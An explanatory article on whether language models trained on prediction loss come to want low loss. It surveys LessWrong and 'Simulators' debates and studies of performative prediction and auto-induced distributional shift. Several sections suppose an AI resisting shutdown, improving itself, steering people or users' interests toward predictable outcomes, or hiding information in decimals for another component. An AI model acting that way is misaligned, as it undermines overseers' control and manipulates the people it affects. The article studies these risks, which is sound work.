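# Training loss versus a language model's own goals

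## What is a language model's training loss, and what happens to it after training?

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, given the words so far. Its training loss is a number that measures how badly it does this on a body of text, and training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower this number. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude all begin this way. Between 2020 and 2022, as such models started to write fluent prose, some writers on AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) said or implied that a model trained this way wants to predict text well. Others replied that the training procedure lowers the loss, and that the model itself need not have this as a goal. Much of the disagreement depends on what computes the loss, and when.

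### Tokens and loss

Language models work with tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A common English word is usually one token, but in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. What the network computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which the units multiply their inputs. Large models have billions of weights or more.

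Given a sequence of tokens, the network produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and only four possible continuations: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

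The prediction loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The other tokens' probabilities do not appear in the formula. They affect the loss only by leaving less probability for the token that came next.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.9 on the right token costs 0.105 nats, 0.5 costs 0.693 and 0.1 costs 2.303. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss on a whole text of *T* tokens is the average over its positions:

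$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to token *x<sub>t</sub>* after reading the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss on that text is 1.034 nats per token. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that trains the same kind of model on sprays of particles, reports the loss in both units. Other papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss in nats. A loss of 0.693 nats is a perplexity of 2, which is what a model would score if it always gave a probability of 0.5 to each of two tokens, one of them correct.

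No model can bring the loss on real text down to zero, because the start of a text does not determine the rest of it. The lowest average loss any predictor can reach is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the text is (*Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*). The ideal predictor therefore often spreads its probability over several possible words. If "all" follows a certain phrase 44% of the time, the best probability to give it is 0.44, and a model that gave it 0.99 would have a higher average loss.

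### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, a procedure that runs outside the network, lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. For each weight, it calculates a slope, called the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves the weight in the opposite direction by the slope times the learning rate, a number people choose in advance.

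Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and only two weights, which are the tokens' logits. Both weights start at 0, so softmax gives each token a probability of 0.5. The training text has A at this position, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693.

For softmax combined with this loss, the gradient on each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the right one. The gradient is therefore −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. With a learning rate of 1, the procedure subtracts these gradients from the logits, which become 0.5 and −0.5. On the next run, the network gives A a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313.

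| Quantity | Before the step | After the step | What computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for A and B | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | The network |
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.731 | Softmax, applied to the network's logits |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | The training program |
| Gradient on A's logit | −0.5 | −0.269 | The training program |

A second step would take the probability of A to 0.823. The steps shrink as the prediction improves because the gradient is the gap between the predicted probability and the correct value.

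A real network differs mainly in scale. Its logits come out of many layers of arithmetic, and a method called backpropagation carries the gradients from the logits back through the layers to every weight. The training program also averages over a batch of many tokens before it changes any weights. As in the table, the network turns an input into logits, and the training program, which has the right answer, compares the logits with it and changes the weights.

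The code for nanoGPT, a small open-source language model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, has the same split. Krishnamurthy (2026) reprints parts of it in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. The function that runs the network takes the correct next tokens as an optional input. If the caller supplies them, one line computes the loss from the finished logits. Otherwise, the loss is `None`, Python's marker for no value. A separate training script runs backpropagation and updates the weights.

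The line of code that computes the loss runs after the network has produced its logits, and no layer of the network takes the loss as an input. The loss computation is therefore not part of the model, even though its code is in the same file as the network.

Even the training program makes little use of the loss's numerical value. In the worked example, the gradient of −0.5 came from the probability and the right answer, and the calculation did not use the loss, 0.693. Programmers print the loss mostly to monitor training.

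### Training on fixed text, generating new text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the training program runs through an enormous collection of existing text, most of it from the web. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

During pretraining, the model's input at each position is the true text up to that point. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. For example, if the text reads "So long and thanks for that", the input for the next position includes "that", even if the model had given "all" a probability of 0.99. The model's predictions affect how its weights change, but no step picks a token from them to add to the text. Krishnamurthy explains that the program computes all positions in parallel, with a mask that keeps each position from using the tokens after it.

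Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used to study how predictable English is. One player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece, and the other supplies the right answer after each miss. Pretraining involves a similar sequence of guesses, but the corrections work differently. A human player learns that a guess was wrong and can resolve to do better. In pretraining, the true token appears in the input for later positions, as it would in any text, and the training program separately changes the weights. Neither is a message to the network that it made a mistake.

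To generate text, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and a surrounding program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. After "So long and thanks for", the program might draw "all". The input is then "So long and thanks for all", for which the textbook example gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this process until it draws a token that marks the end. A stretch of text or action that the model produces this way is called a rollout. In a rollout, unlike in pretraining, each output becomes part of the input for everything after it.

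Deployment is the use of a trained model, normally with its weights fixed and no loss computed. Usually nobody could compute a loss, because a person who asks a question has not supplied the answer, so there is no correct next token to compare with the model's prediction. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the network's input and intermediate results but not its weights. Developers can, however, continue training a model after release, which Krishnamurthy calls continual learning and treats as an extension of the standard scheme.

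After training ends, anyone who can run a model and read its probabilities can still measure its loss on a text whose continuation they already know. OpenAI does this with its own models, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code, which was held out of the training text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from these figures that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Measuring loss this way doesn't change the model's weights, and the result goes to the people who ran the test. A running model might still infer its own errors from signs in the text it reads, but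 the loss is not among its inputs.

### When the model's own outputs are scored

Today's assistants are base models that have gone through further training. One of the later stages, instruction tuning, uses the same prediction loss on example instructions and replies, so it too works from fixed text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text, called rollouts, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each rollout a score, the reward, which the training program uses to change the weights. In an example Krishnamurthy takes from nanochat, Karpathy's successor to nanoGPT, the model writes several answers to a school mathematics problem, and a short program gives 1 to each answer whose final number is correct and 0 to the rest. The training program then subtracts the average score from each. If one answer in four is right, it ends up with +0.75 and each wrong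 one with −0.25, and the weight update makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. The reward, like the loss, comes from outside the network. But the model now produces the text used for the update, and a token early in a rollout can raise the reward by affecting what the model writes later, which can't happen when it predicts fixed text.

### Two claims about the same model

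"The model is trained to minimize loss" and "the model wants to minimize loss" sound alike but mean different things.

The first sentence is passive and omits what does the minimizing, which is gradient descent. Gradient descent changes the model's weights so that the loss goes down. This is true of every base model, although "minimize" overstates the result, because in practice the procedure stops well short of the lowest possible loss.

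The second sentence is about the trained network, and whether it is true depends on what counts as wanting. A goal, as used here, is something a system represents and selects its outputs to bring about. Giving accurate probabilities is not enough to show that a model has low loss as its goal. The network would have to represent its loss, or the accuracy of its predictions, and favour some tokens over others because of their expected effect on that quantity.

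The two-weight model shows that a model can be trained to minimize loss without having that as its own goal. Gradient descent lowered its loss from 0.693 to 0.313, so in the ordinary sense it was trained to minimize loss. Yet it contains only the numbers 0.5 and −0.5, and neither represents the loss or anything else about its situation. The example doesn't rule out such a goal in large networks, whose billions of weights leave room for much more internal structure. Training on prediction might in principle produce one, but showing that it had would require evidence beyond the fact that the network was trained to minimize loss.

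Many people use "wants" more loosely, for any system whose behaviour tends towards some result. By that usage, a good predictor wants to predict well simply because it does predict well, and the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. But the two-weight model then also wants to say A, because it tends towards A.

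## Who said that language models want to minimize loss, and what was the reply?

The question of what a language model wants came up in 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. Most of the exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI where many people write under pseudonyms. It began with a disagreement over whether GPT-2 was a "utility maximizer".

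### GPT-2 and the utility maximizer

A utility maximizer is an agent that picks whichever action it expects to lead to the best outcome by some measure of its own. Early writers on AI risk mostly had such agents in mind, because an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In *Implications of GPT-2*, Gurkenglas (2019) suggested that language models might offer a way to avoid this problem. A better version of GPT-2 could write one side of a Turing test, a typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. If the judge couldn't tell, people would have a source of human-level conversation without having set out to build a utility maximizer.

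A commenter objected that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to minimize a loss function, which sounded much like maximizing utility. Gurkenglas replied that a utility maximizer chooses actions by their predicted utility, while a neural net "chooses weight adjustments" to improve its score. Gradient descent, not the network, makes those adjustments, but the contrast still holds because changing weights to lower a loss involves no plan for acting on the world.

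The commenter then pointed out that the weights might contain an implicit model of the world, and Gurkenglas conceded this. The commenter went on to imagine that training had produced a network with a goal, and that one day it gave a harmful output that caused people to run it many more times on inputs where its loss would be perfect. Gurkenglas asked why the network would do this, since it has no preference for being run. Its predictions during training don't affect which text comes next, so a habit of trying to arrange its future inputs would only have made its predictions worse. Gurkenglas also asked what minimizing the loss could mean once training is over and the loss is undefined.

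In response to this pressure, the commenter first narrowed the claim to a system that cares only about the prediction it is making now. The commenter then decided that the harmful scenario was really about an "inner optimizer", a network that has acquired an objective of its own during training. The commenter kept one part of the original idea, writing that without an inner optimizer, the system "attempts" to minimize its expected loss on text like its training text. The commenter put "attempts" in quotation marks and ended with a note about needing to think more.

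In another LessWrong discussion of GPT-2, one participant granted that the model only produces a next word, but suggested that a sufficiently complex training algorithm, designed to minimize prediction error, might seek out resources to make the perfect language model. Another replied that the algorithms in use are variants of gradient descent, which take up less than a page of code and search among possible models for one that fits the data. On this view, gradient descent itself minimizes the loss without wanting to, and an algorithm that acquired resources would have to search among possible plans instead, with a different objective.

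### Calculators, chameleons and roles

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was far more capable than GPT-2. In July of that year, a LessWrong reader asked whether research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, had anything to do with GPT-3. Alignment researchers wrote about goals, utility functions and deception, but the reader saw none of these in GPT-3, a huge model for predicting text. The reader thought a description in terms of goals might turn out to fit, but that someone would first have to demonstrate this.

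One reply was that GPT-3 was too stupid to show the dangerous behaviour yet. A sceptic responded by imagining someone who reasons the same way about a graphing calculator. This person says the calculator is harmless only because it is too stupid to notice that murdering its owner would help it achieve its goal of multiplying numbers, so if engineers keep improving calculators, one will eventually kill its owner. The sceptic thought this reasoning went wrong, probably in its use of words like "goals" and "stupidity". Calling a calculator stupid suggests that a cleverer one would pursue the same goal by better means, but a calculator has no such goal. Some of the talk about GPT-3 might contain a less obvious version of this mistake.

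The person who gave the "too stupid" reply thought this worry was reasonable, and answered that people know how a calculator works. Engineers programmed each calculation directly, so they can be sure it has no goals and hardly any model of the world. With GPT-3, people knew only that training had strengthened whatever made it predict well. GPT-3 might contain a model of the world or goal-directed behaviour, or might gain them as developers scaled it up. The respondent was fairly confident about the world model and "rather uncertain" about the goals.

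This is a good answer to the calculator comparison, but it concedes a lot, because it doesn't rely on GPT-3 having the goal of predicting text or any other particular goal. The worry is now about what might be in the weights, which the training loss does not settle.

The same month, the philosopher David Chalmers addressed the question in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues (2020). Chalmers thought that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent and seemed to have no goals or preferences "beyond completing text". He saw it as more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them, in which case the systems it drives might be the right things to examine for agency.

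"Beyond completing text" is ambiguous. It might mean that GPT-3 has one goal, completing text, or that it has none. Chalmers offered the passage as a first impression and didn't elaborate. In the same collection, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example that illustrates the chameleon image. GPT-3 continues as whichever speaker the prompt introduces, so it speaks well of science as Sarah, who likes science, and badly of it as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Askell concluded that the model has no coherent identity or beliefs across contexts, and attributed this to its training on text written by many different people.

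Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented extensively with GPT-3, preferred to think of GPT as an agent. On the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, Gwern remarked that long-time users come to see GPT as an agent that cares only about playing many roles. This view also fits Sarah and Bob, who would both be played by a single actor who has no opinion about science and wants to play each part well.

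### Why GPT "wants" to mesa-optimize

In September 2020 John Maxwell used the disputed verb "wants" in the title of a LessWrong post, "Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this". A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. Maxwell argued that training on prediction could produce one, and used a rhyming poem about cheeses as an example.

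After the words "Cheddar is", the obvious next word in the poem is "orange". But almost nothing rhymes with "orange", so a poet with the next line in mind would avoid it, and Maxwell's version ends the line with "marigold", to rhyme with "old". A program can find such words by beam search, which keeps several continuations going at once and looks for the one whose words have the highest combined probability. A network that did something similar internally would give "marigold" a higher probability than a network that considered only the next word. Its loss on the poem would be lower, so gradient descent would shift the weights towards computations that look ahead. Maxwell feared that a network that had learned to search through a poem's continuations might use the same machinery elsewhere, for instance to make plans.

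In this argument, all the pressure towards looking ahead comes from gradient descent, so GPT doesn't need to want anything. In the body of the post, Maxwell describes this pressure as a shift in the weights during training. The title could have been "Why gradient descent might turn GPT into a mesa-optimizer" without changing the reasoning.

Maxwell's critics used similar language. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that looking ahead would help much, because text is like the weather in that even an excellent forecast soon becomes worthless as it extends further ahead. A model's guess and the author's actual words diverge within a few steps. Nostalgebraist also wrote that GPT is "trying to be optimal" at predicting the next step, and that an optimal predictor would already have used any information it could gain by looking ahead. Maxwell replied that real models are well short of optimal,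 so a new method can still improve them. Although Maxwell wrote "wants" and nostalgebraist wrote "trying", they were disagreeing about which computations would be useful in training, and neither argued about whether GPT had desires.

### The roleplayer as an extra hypothesis

Janus, a pseudonymous writer, gave the fullest reply to the literal reading in "Simulators", a long essay published on 2 September 2022 and based on work done at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Janus used "GPT" for any model of this design trained to predict the next token. The section "Roleplay sans player" opens with an anecdote in which Napoleon asks the astronomer Laplace why his huge book on the system of the world never mentions the world's creator, and Laplace answers that he had no need of that hypothesis.

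Janus's target was Gwern's actor, or at least a natural way to understand it. Suppose someone tells you that an agent values predicting text correctly. Janus thought you should then expect three things of it:

- It wants text to be easier to predict. Given the chance, it will write more predictable text, or influence its surroundings so that it receives easier prompts.
- It wants to become better at predicting, and will improve itself if it can.
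- It doesn't want anyone to stop it from predicting, and will prevent its own shutdown if it can.

These behaviours are examples of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to share many intermediate goals. They are also why utility maximizers first seemed dangerous.

Janus wrote that such behaviour would be very unexpected in GPT. Training on fixed text never samples the model's output or judges it by its consequences, so it gives no reason to expect the model to have preferences about how those consequences affect later predictions. In Janus's view, GPT roleplays, but that doesn't imply it is an agent who wants to play roles. That claim also assumes a single coherent roleplayer who is always present behind the characters and values roleplaying for its own sake, and Janus had not noticed any evidence of one.

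A blogger who introduced the essay to a wider audience gave an example. A person whose job was to predict the text of an old manuscript as accurately as possible might phone the Oxford librarian who looks after it. A language model may well be able to explain how to call a librarian, but it doesn't consider calling one to improve its prediction.

The argument works well against an agent that cares about its predictions over time. It is weaker against the system that the commenter on GPT-2 had fallen back to in 2019, which cares only about its current prediction. Such a system would have no interest in easier text later on, self-improvement or staying switched on, so all three of Janus's expectations would fail, yet it would still, in a limited sense, want to predict well. Janus has only the Laplace argument against this version, that the want explains nothing that the training doesn't already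 explain. That is a reasonable ground for leaving the want out of an account of GPT, but it doesn't prove that no network contains it.

Janus also argued from how training works rather than from tests in which a model could have done one of the three things but didn't. Observation alone could not have settled much in 2022, when a base model typically produced text on request and had few ways to improve itself or resist shutdown, whatever its goals.

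### The comparison with physics

Janus found it about as natural to call GPT an agent who only cares about accurate prediction as to call physics an agent who only cares about moving the universe along according to the laws of physics. You can describe physics this way without getting anything wrong, but the agent adds nothing to what the laws already explain.

The comparison with physics also accounts for the agents that appear in GPT's output. The laws of physics have no aims, but some of the things that obey them, such as animals, do. Two students obey the same laws, yet one may fail an exam and the other pass, so we attribute the result to the student rather than to physics. Janus proposed to talk about GPT in the same way. The network is the simulator, a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. The characters and processes that appear in the text are simulacra,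 and any goals belong to them, for as long as the text keeps them going. The network will continue an ambitious villain's schemes, but it will just as readily write the mistake that ruins them, because stories often go that way. If the scene changes and the villain disappears, the network does nothing to bring the villain back.

The comparison with the laws of physics has limits, one of which Janus acknowledged. A student's knowledge is in the student, but much of what a GPT character knows comes from the network's weights, so the rule and the character are less cleanly separated than in physics. Another difference matters more for the question of goals. The laws of physics are never wrong, and no procedure shaped them to be accurate, whereas a network's predictions are often wrong, and gradient descent has adjusted the network an enormous number of times to improve them. It therefore makes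 sense to ask whether training left something like a goal inside a network, though it would not make sense to ask this about the laws of physics. Janus allowed for this possibility, since the account holds only if the network has not picked up some other objective during training. Whether a given network has goals of its own depends on what is in its weights, though the comparison makes it easy to imagine that it has none.

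Someone who rejects the roleplayer view does not have to accept the simulator view either. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) describes a model that wrote reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of a truthful character ought to admit to never having heard of the film. The simpler description, that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data, explains the reviews better, because a text that begins like a film review usually goes on to review the film.

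### How many people meant it literally?

Janus was careful not to attribute the literal view to Gwern, saying only that Gwern's words did not rule it out. A footnote in the essay adds that, after the two had talked, Gwern's view seemed closer to seeing physics itself as an agent that minimizes free energy. That phrase comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience. Free energy is, roughly, a measure of how badly a system's expectations fit what it senses, and the theory holds that living things reduce it both by revising their expectations and by acting to make the world fit them. *Predictive Minds* (2023) applied the theory to language models and concluded that they mostly fit it, except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions. The paper suggested that if developers closed that loop, models might acquire a drive to reduce prediction error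 by changing the world. This drive is close to the first of Janus's three expectations, but the paper describes it as a possibility for future systems.

The question of who held the literal view came up at the end of 2022, in the comments on Beth Barnes's post *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* (2022). Barnes doubted that calling models simulators added much to describing them in terms of their training data. A commenter defended the simulator framing as a corrective to confused claims that GPT-3 was a traditional rational agent. Another participant was surprised that anyone had made such claims and asked for examples. The answer was that they mostly came up in person, with people who had just read introductory material on AI safety. It included only one written example.

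That post, *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?*, is the best written example on offer, but it hardly supports the charge. The base objective is the quantity that a training procedure optimizes, and the questioner, who calls this "probably a noob question", asks how to state it for GPT-3. It might be to predict the next word, to predict it assuming that the text is typical of the internet in 2019, or to predict it assuming that the text is a random sample from the training data. The last option is closest to what OpenAI did, but it doesn't define how well GPT-3 performs on prompts from outside that data. The questioner wanted a definition that covered such prompts in order to say what it would mean for GPT-3 to end up with a different objective from the one it was trained on. Someone who believed that GPT-3 simply wants low loss would not need to ask. That belief appears only in the discussion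 underneath, where a participant imagines an opponent who thinks that "you get what you train for", an agent trying to maximize predictive accuracy.

In a discussion that quoted "Simulators", one commenter insisted that GPT has a simple, "explicitly programmed" utility function and wants to find the best token. The commenter reasoned that GPT is a hill-climbing algorithm, and that a hill-climber must contain a measure of height. This confuses gradient descent, which is a kind of hill-climbing (or hill-descending, since the loss goes down), with the network it produces. Someone replied in one sentence that the commenter had described the training signal, not the utility function.

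Far more often, people who knew the difference used the short form anyway, as Maxwell did with "wants" and nostalgebraist did with "trying". In a later debate over the merits of "Simulators", a critic of the essay likewise referred to the prediction objective that language models "optimize". Another participant objected that it would be more accurate to say the loss function optimizes the model, and that the critic's wording would lead people to false beliefs. This correction is also a little loose, because a loss function is only a formula and doesn't optimize anything itself.

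Nobody knows how many people believed the claim literally, because nobody counted and remarks made in person leave no record. The written exchange suggests that they were few and mostly new to the subject. Barnes described one way the claim might come true. A model with extensive knowledge of language models could begin to treat its text as the output of a language model that is trying to maximize predictive accuracy. If this improved its predictions, training might build that imagined predictor into the network. Barnes called this speculative and was unsure whether it would ever matter.

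The shorthand is harmless when it means only that a model predicts well, but it causes trouble when someone draws a conclusion that would follow only from a real desire. Janus had seen several people conclude, as in the first of the three expectations, that GPT might want to write text that makes its future predictions easier.

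## Does training on prediction teach a model to make text easier to predict?

The idea that GPT might write text that makes its later predictions easier is narrower than the claim that it wants low loss, and so easier to check against how training works. Training could favour this behaviour only if the model's output affected the text it later had to predict, and if the resulting drop in loss made the model more likely to produce such output. Neither happens when a model trains on existing text.

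### Predictions that change nothing

The LessWrong post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining consequence-blind because a model's predictions never change the text it is trained on.

Janus made the same point with a term from ethics, writing that predictive accuracy applies optimization pressure "deontologically". Under a deontological rule, such as a ban on lying, whether an act is wrong depends on the kind of act it is, not on its consequences. Prediction loss is similar because its formula has no term for what the prediction might cause. AI safety researchers call training myopic, or short-sighted, when it evaluates each output only by its immediate score.

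Suppose a text can continue with A or B, and each occurs half the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats either way. If the model instead gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, as if to push the text towards A, its loss is 0.105 nats when A occurs and 2.303 when B does, an average of 1.204. The skewed forecast raises the average loss by 0.511 nats and has no benefit, since A still occurs half the time and the later text is unchanged. Gradient descent would also undo the skew. The average gradient on A's logit is the forecast probability minus the actual frequency, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so each step lowers the logit until the forecast returns to 0.5.

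A commenter on the LessWrong post gave another example, using the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One part of a model has to predict the tenth number, 55. Another part, which can't calculate Fibonacci numbers, has to predict the eleventh, 89. The stronger part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the weaker part only has to add 55 and 34. Training on existing text would not produce this trick, because the weaker part always receives the true text, 55, and the extra decimals only make the stronger part's prediction wrong.

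### When outputs shape the later text

The result can change if the forecast affects the text that follows. Suppose people read the forecast before writing the rest of the text, and write more formulaically when it is confident. A and B are still equally likely, but the loss on the later text is 2.0 nats after the honest forecast and only 0.5 after the shaded one. The total loss is then 2.69 nats for the honest forecast and 1.70 for the shaded one. If training counts the later loss as part of the forecast's loss, it favors shading. It would do so whenever shading reduced the later loss by more than 0.511 nats.

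Even here, ordinary gradient descent gives no such credit. It treats each token in the resulting text as given and adjusts the model only to make that token more probable. At the position of A or B, the gradient is still 0.4 toward honesty, and the 1.5 nats saved later do not affect it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a very similar test. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A bad prediction in one round therefore makes the next round easier. A program trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it did not learn to make bad predictions for this purpose.

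The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. It ranks the learners by their loss at the end of each interval. By then, a learner that made the bad prediction a round earlier is already benefiting from it. The system now often failed the test, although the loss function was the same. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive as present in both cases but hidden from plain gradient descent. In this test, they could hide it again by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence. Moving the learners did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger changes in users' interests.

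Language models go through several kinds of training and use, which differ in both respects:

| Setup | Do the model's outputs shape later text? | Does training credit them with the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on existing text | No | No |
| Instruction tuning on existing replies | No | No |
| Deployment with fixed weights | Yes | No, because there is no training |
| Retraining on text the model wrote or influenced | Yes | Not through ordinary gradient descent |
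| Selecting among copies by loss on text they influenced | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on whole rollouts | Yes | Yes, if the effect raises the reward |

Developers also compare training runs and keep the better ones, which is a kind of outer loop. But if they compare the runs' losses on the same held-out text, no run can gain by influencing that text.

The reward in reinforcement learning usually measures something other than predictability, such as a correct answer, but there are exceptions. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for its own confidence, measured by how far its next-token probabilities were from equal across the vocabulary. They averaged this over each answer and applied the result to every token in it, so an early sentence was rewarded if it led to text that the model could continue confidently. On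 one set of mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion weights improved from 54.4% to 61.2% correct, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained with the right answers. Its reasoning also grew longer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) similarly rewarded low entropy in the model's predictions over its own response.

In these cases, researchers did train a model to write text that it could easily predict, but they had to build in that objective. Predictable text can also be a side effect of training for something else. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a model more confident in its first token, mainly on examples with high rewards, and made its answers more alike. So predictable prose is weak evidence that an assistant has learned to make prediction easier.

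### A predictor in a loop

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, gave an early version of the fixed-corpus argument in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019). Gradient descent edits a model so that it would have done better on a prediction it has already made. If people fix the training data and their order in advance, these edits do not train the model to seek easier files. Within two weeks he had become less confident, and he explained why in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019).

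The new worry was about interactive environments, where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Byrnes imagined asking a future system to complete a sentence that names a promising material for solar cells, then training it on journal articles about whatever material it named. Suppose the candidates are pyrite and hematite, and articles about pyrite tend to be nonsense while those about hematite are clear. Byrnes assumed that the system fills in a blank by comparing several longer stories and choosing the most coherent one. From past training, it predicts that an article about the material it names will follow. The story that continues with a sensible article on hematite is more coherent, so the system names hematite, partly because of the input it predicts will come next.

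In a stranger example, the system predicts a plea for help from someone trapped in a computer who will suffer unless the operators send zeros. The plea is an unlikely continuation, but if the operators comply, the long string of zeros that follows is very easy to predict.

A commenter called interstice objected that the solar-cell system reasons badly. If naming pyrite reliably brings an article about pyrite, then the article's strangeness is no evidence against "pyrite". A program that sampled from properly computed probabilities would name pyrite with the probability the model assigned to it. Interstice also argued that gradient descent would make the plea for help less probable, because the plea is a bad prediction at the point where it appears, however easy the zeros after it would be to predict.

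Byrnes accepted the point about logic, but expected that a practical system would rely on rules of thumb and sometimes make the mistake, as people do. On gradient descent, Byrnes replied that the argument assumed only that training rewards abilities which could combine to produce manipulation, not that it rewards manipulation itself. For instance, considering the wider context and learning what causes what both help to predict the next word. A system with these abilities might calculate that an output it had rated likely would cause something it had rated unlikely. It should then raise its estimate of the effect, but it might lower its estimate of the output instead.

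This answer is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the one people usually make about GPT. In this version, the manipulation is an error in reasoning, which training does not favour and would tend to correct wherever the error made a prediction worse. The argument also depends on the system choosing among whole stories rather than one token at a time, and interstice noted that recent systems did not seem to show the problem. Byrnes labelled the post as brainstorming and invited readers to test the idea on language models.

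*Predictors as Agents*, another post from these discussions, considered a model that trains on a world its own predictions affect. In its example, a predictor watches an AI lab through a camera, and the staff read its forecasts. If it predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob may become suspicious and spread rumours, which leads Alice to denounce him. If it predicts that Alice will support Bob, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Each prediction is a fixed point, meaning that it comes true if the predictor makes it. The post argued that a powerful predictor would choose whichever fixed point was easier to predict in detail, and could end up steering people this way.

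The author later added a note at the top saying that this argument was wrong. Suppose the model predicts the quarrel with 70% probability and the peace with 30%, and the data contains them in those proportions. The average gradient on the quarrel's logit is then 0.7 − 0.7, or zero, even if the peace would be much easier to predict in detail. Further training makes the model better at describing quarrels but doesn't make it predict fewer of them. The proportions may drift, and which fixed points the model favours will depend on what it learns most easily, but nothing pushes it towards the lowest loss.

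The question matters for retraining because developers increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. Forecasts that influence what they forecast are known as performative predictions. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the loop in which a deployed model's predictions change the data for its next version. Such a loop can settle on accurate forecasts without making the world easy to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which the forecasts match the frequency of outcomes exactly but explain none of the variation in them, even though a forecaster could do better by steering events.

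Loops can also make people more predictable when nobody has selected for that. In the comments on John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Abram Demski described someone who keeps asking a predictor what they will do and then tries to do it. This makes their behaviour a little more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and their behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski noted that the person and the predictor together arrive at self-fulfilling predictions, even though the learning algorithm isn't searching for them.

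### Preparing for later tokens

Pretraining does reward one kind of preparation for later predictions. A language model stores intermediate results at each position, and later positions can use them, so backpropagation carries gradients from later losses back to earlier computations. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, which it doesn't need for the next word but may need later.

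Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much language models prepare for later predictions. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with the gradients from later positions cut off, so that training shaped the computation at each position only for the prediction made there. On an artificial task that required preparation, the ordinary models reached almost zero loss, while the others did little better than a program that always answers zero.

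On ordinary text, the difference was small. A model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use information from earlier positions scored 5.33. So most of the information that later positions used had also been useful at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to improve only its current prediction at each position, while giving it access to the ordinary model's stored results for the earlier text. It scored 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary model's loss is about 0.02 nats per token higher because it prepares for later tokens. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

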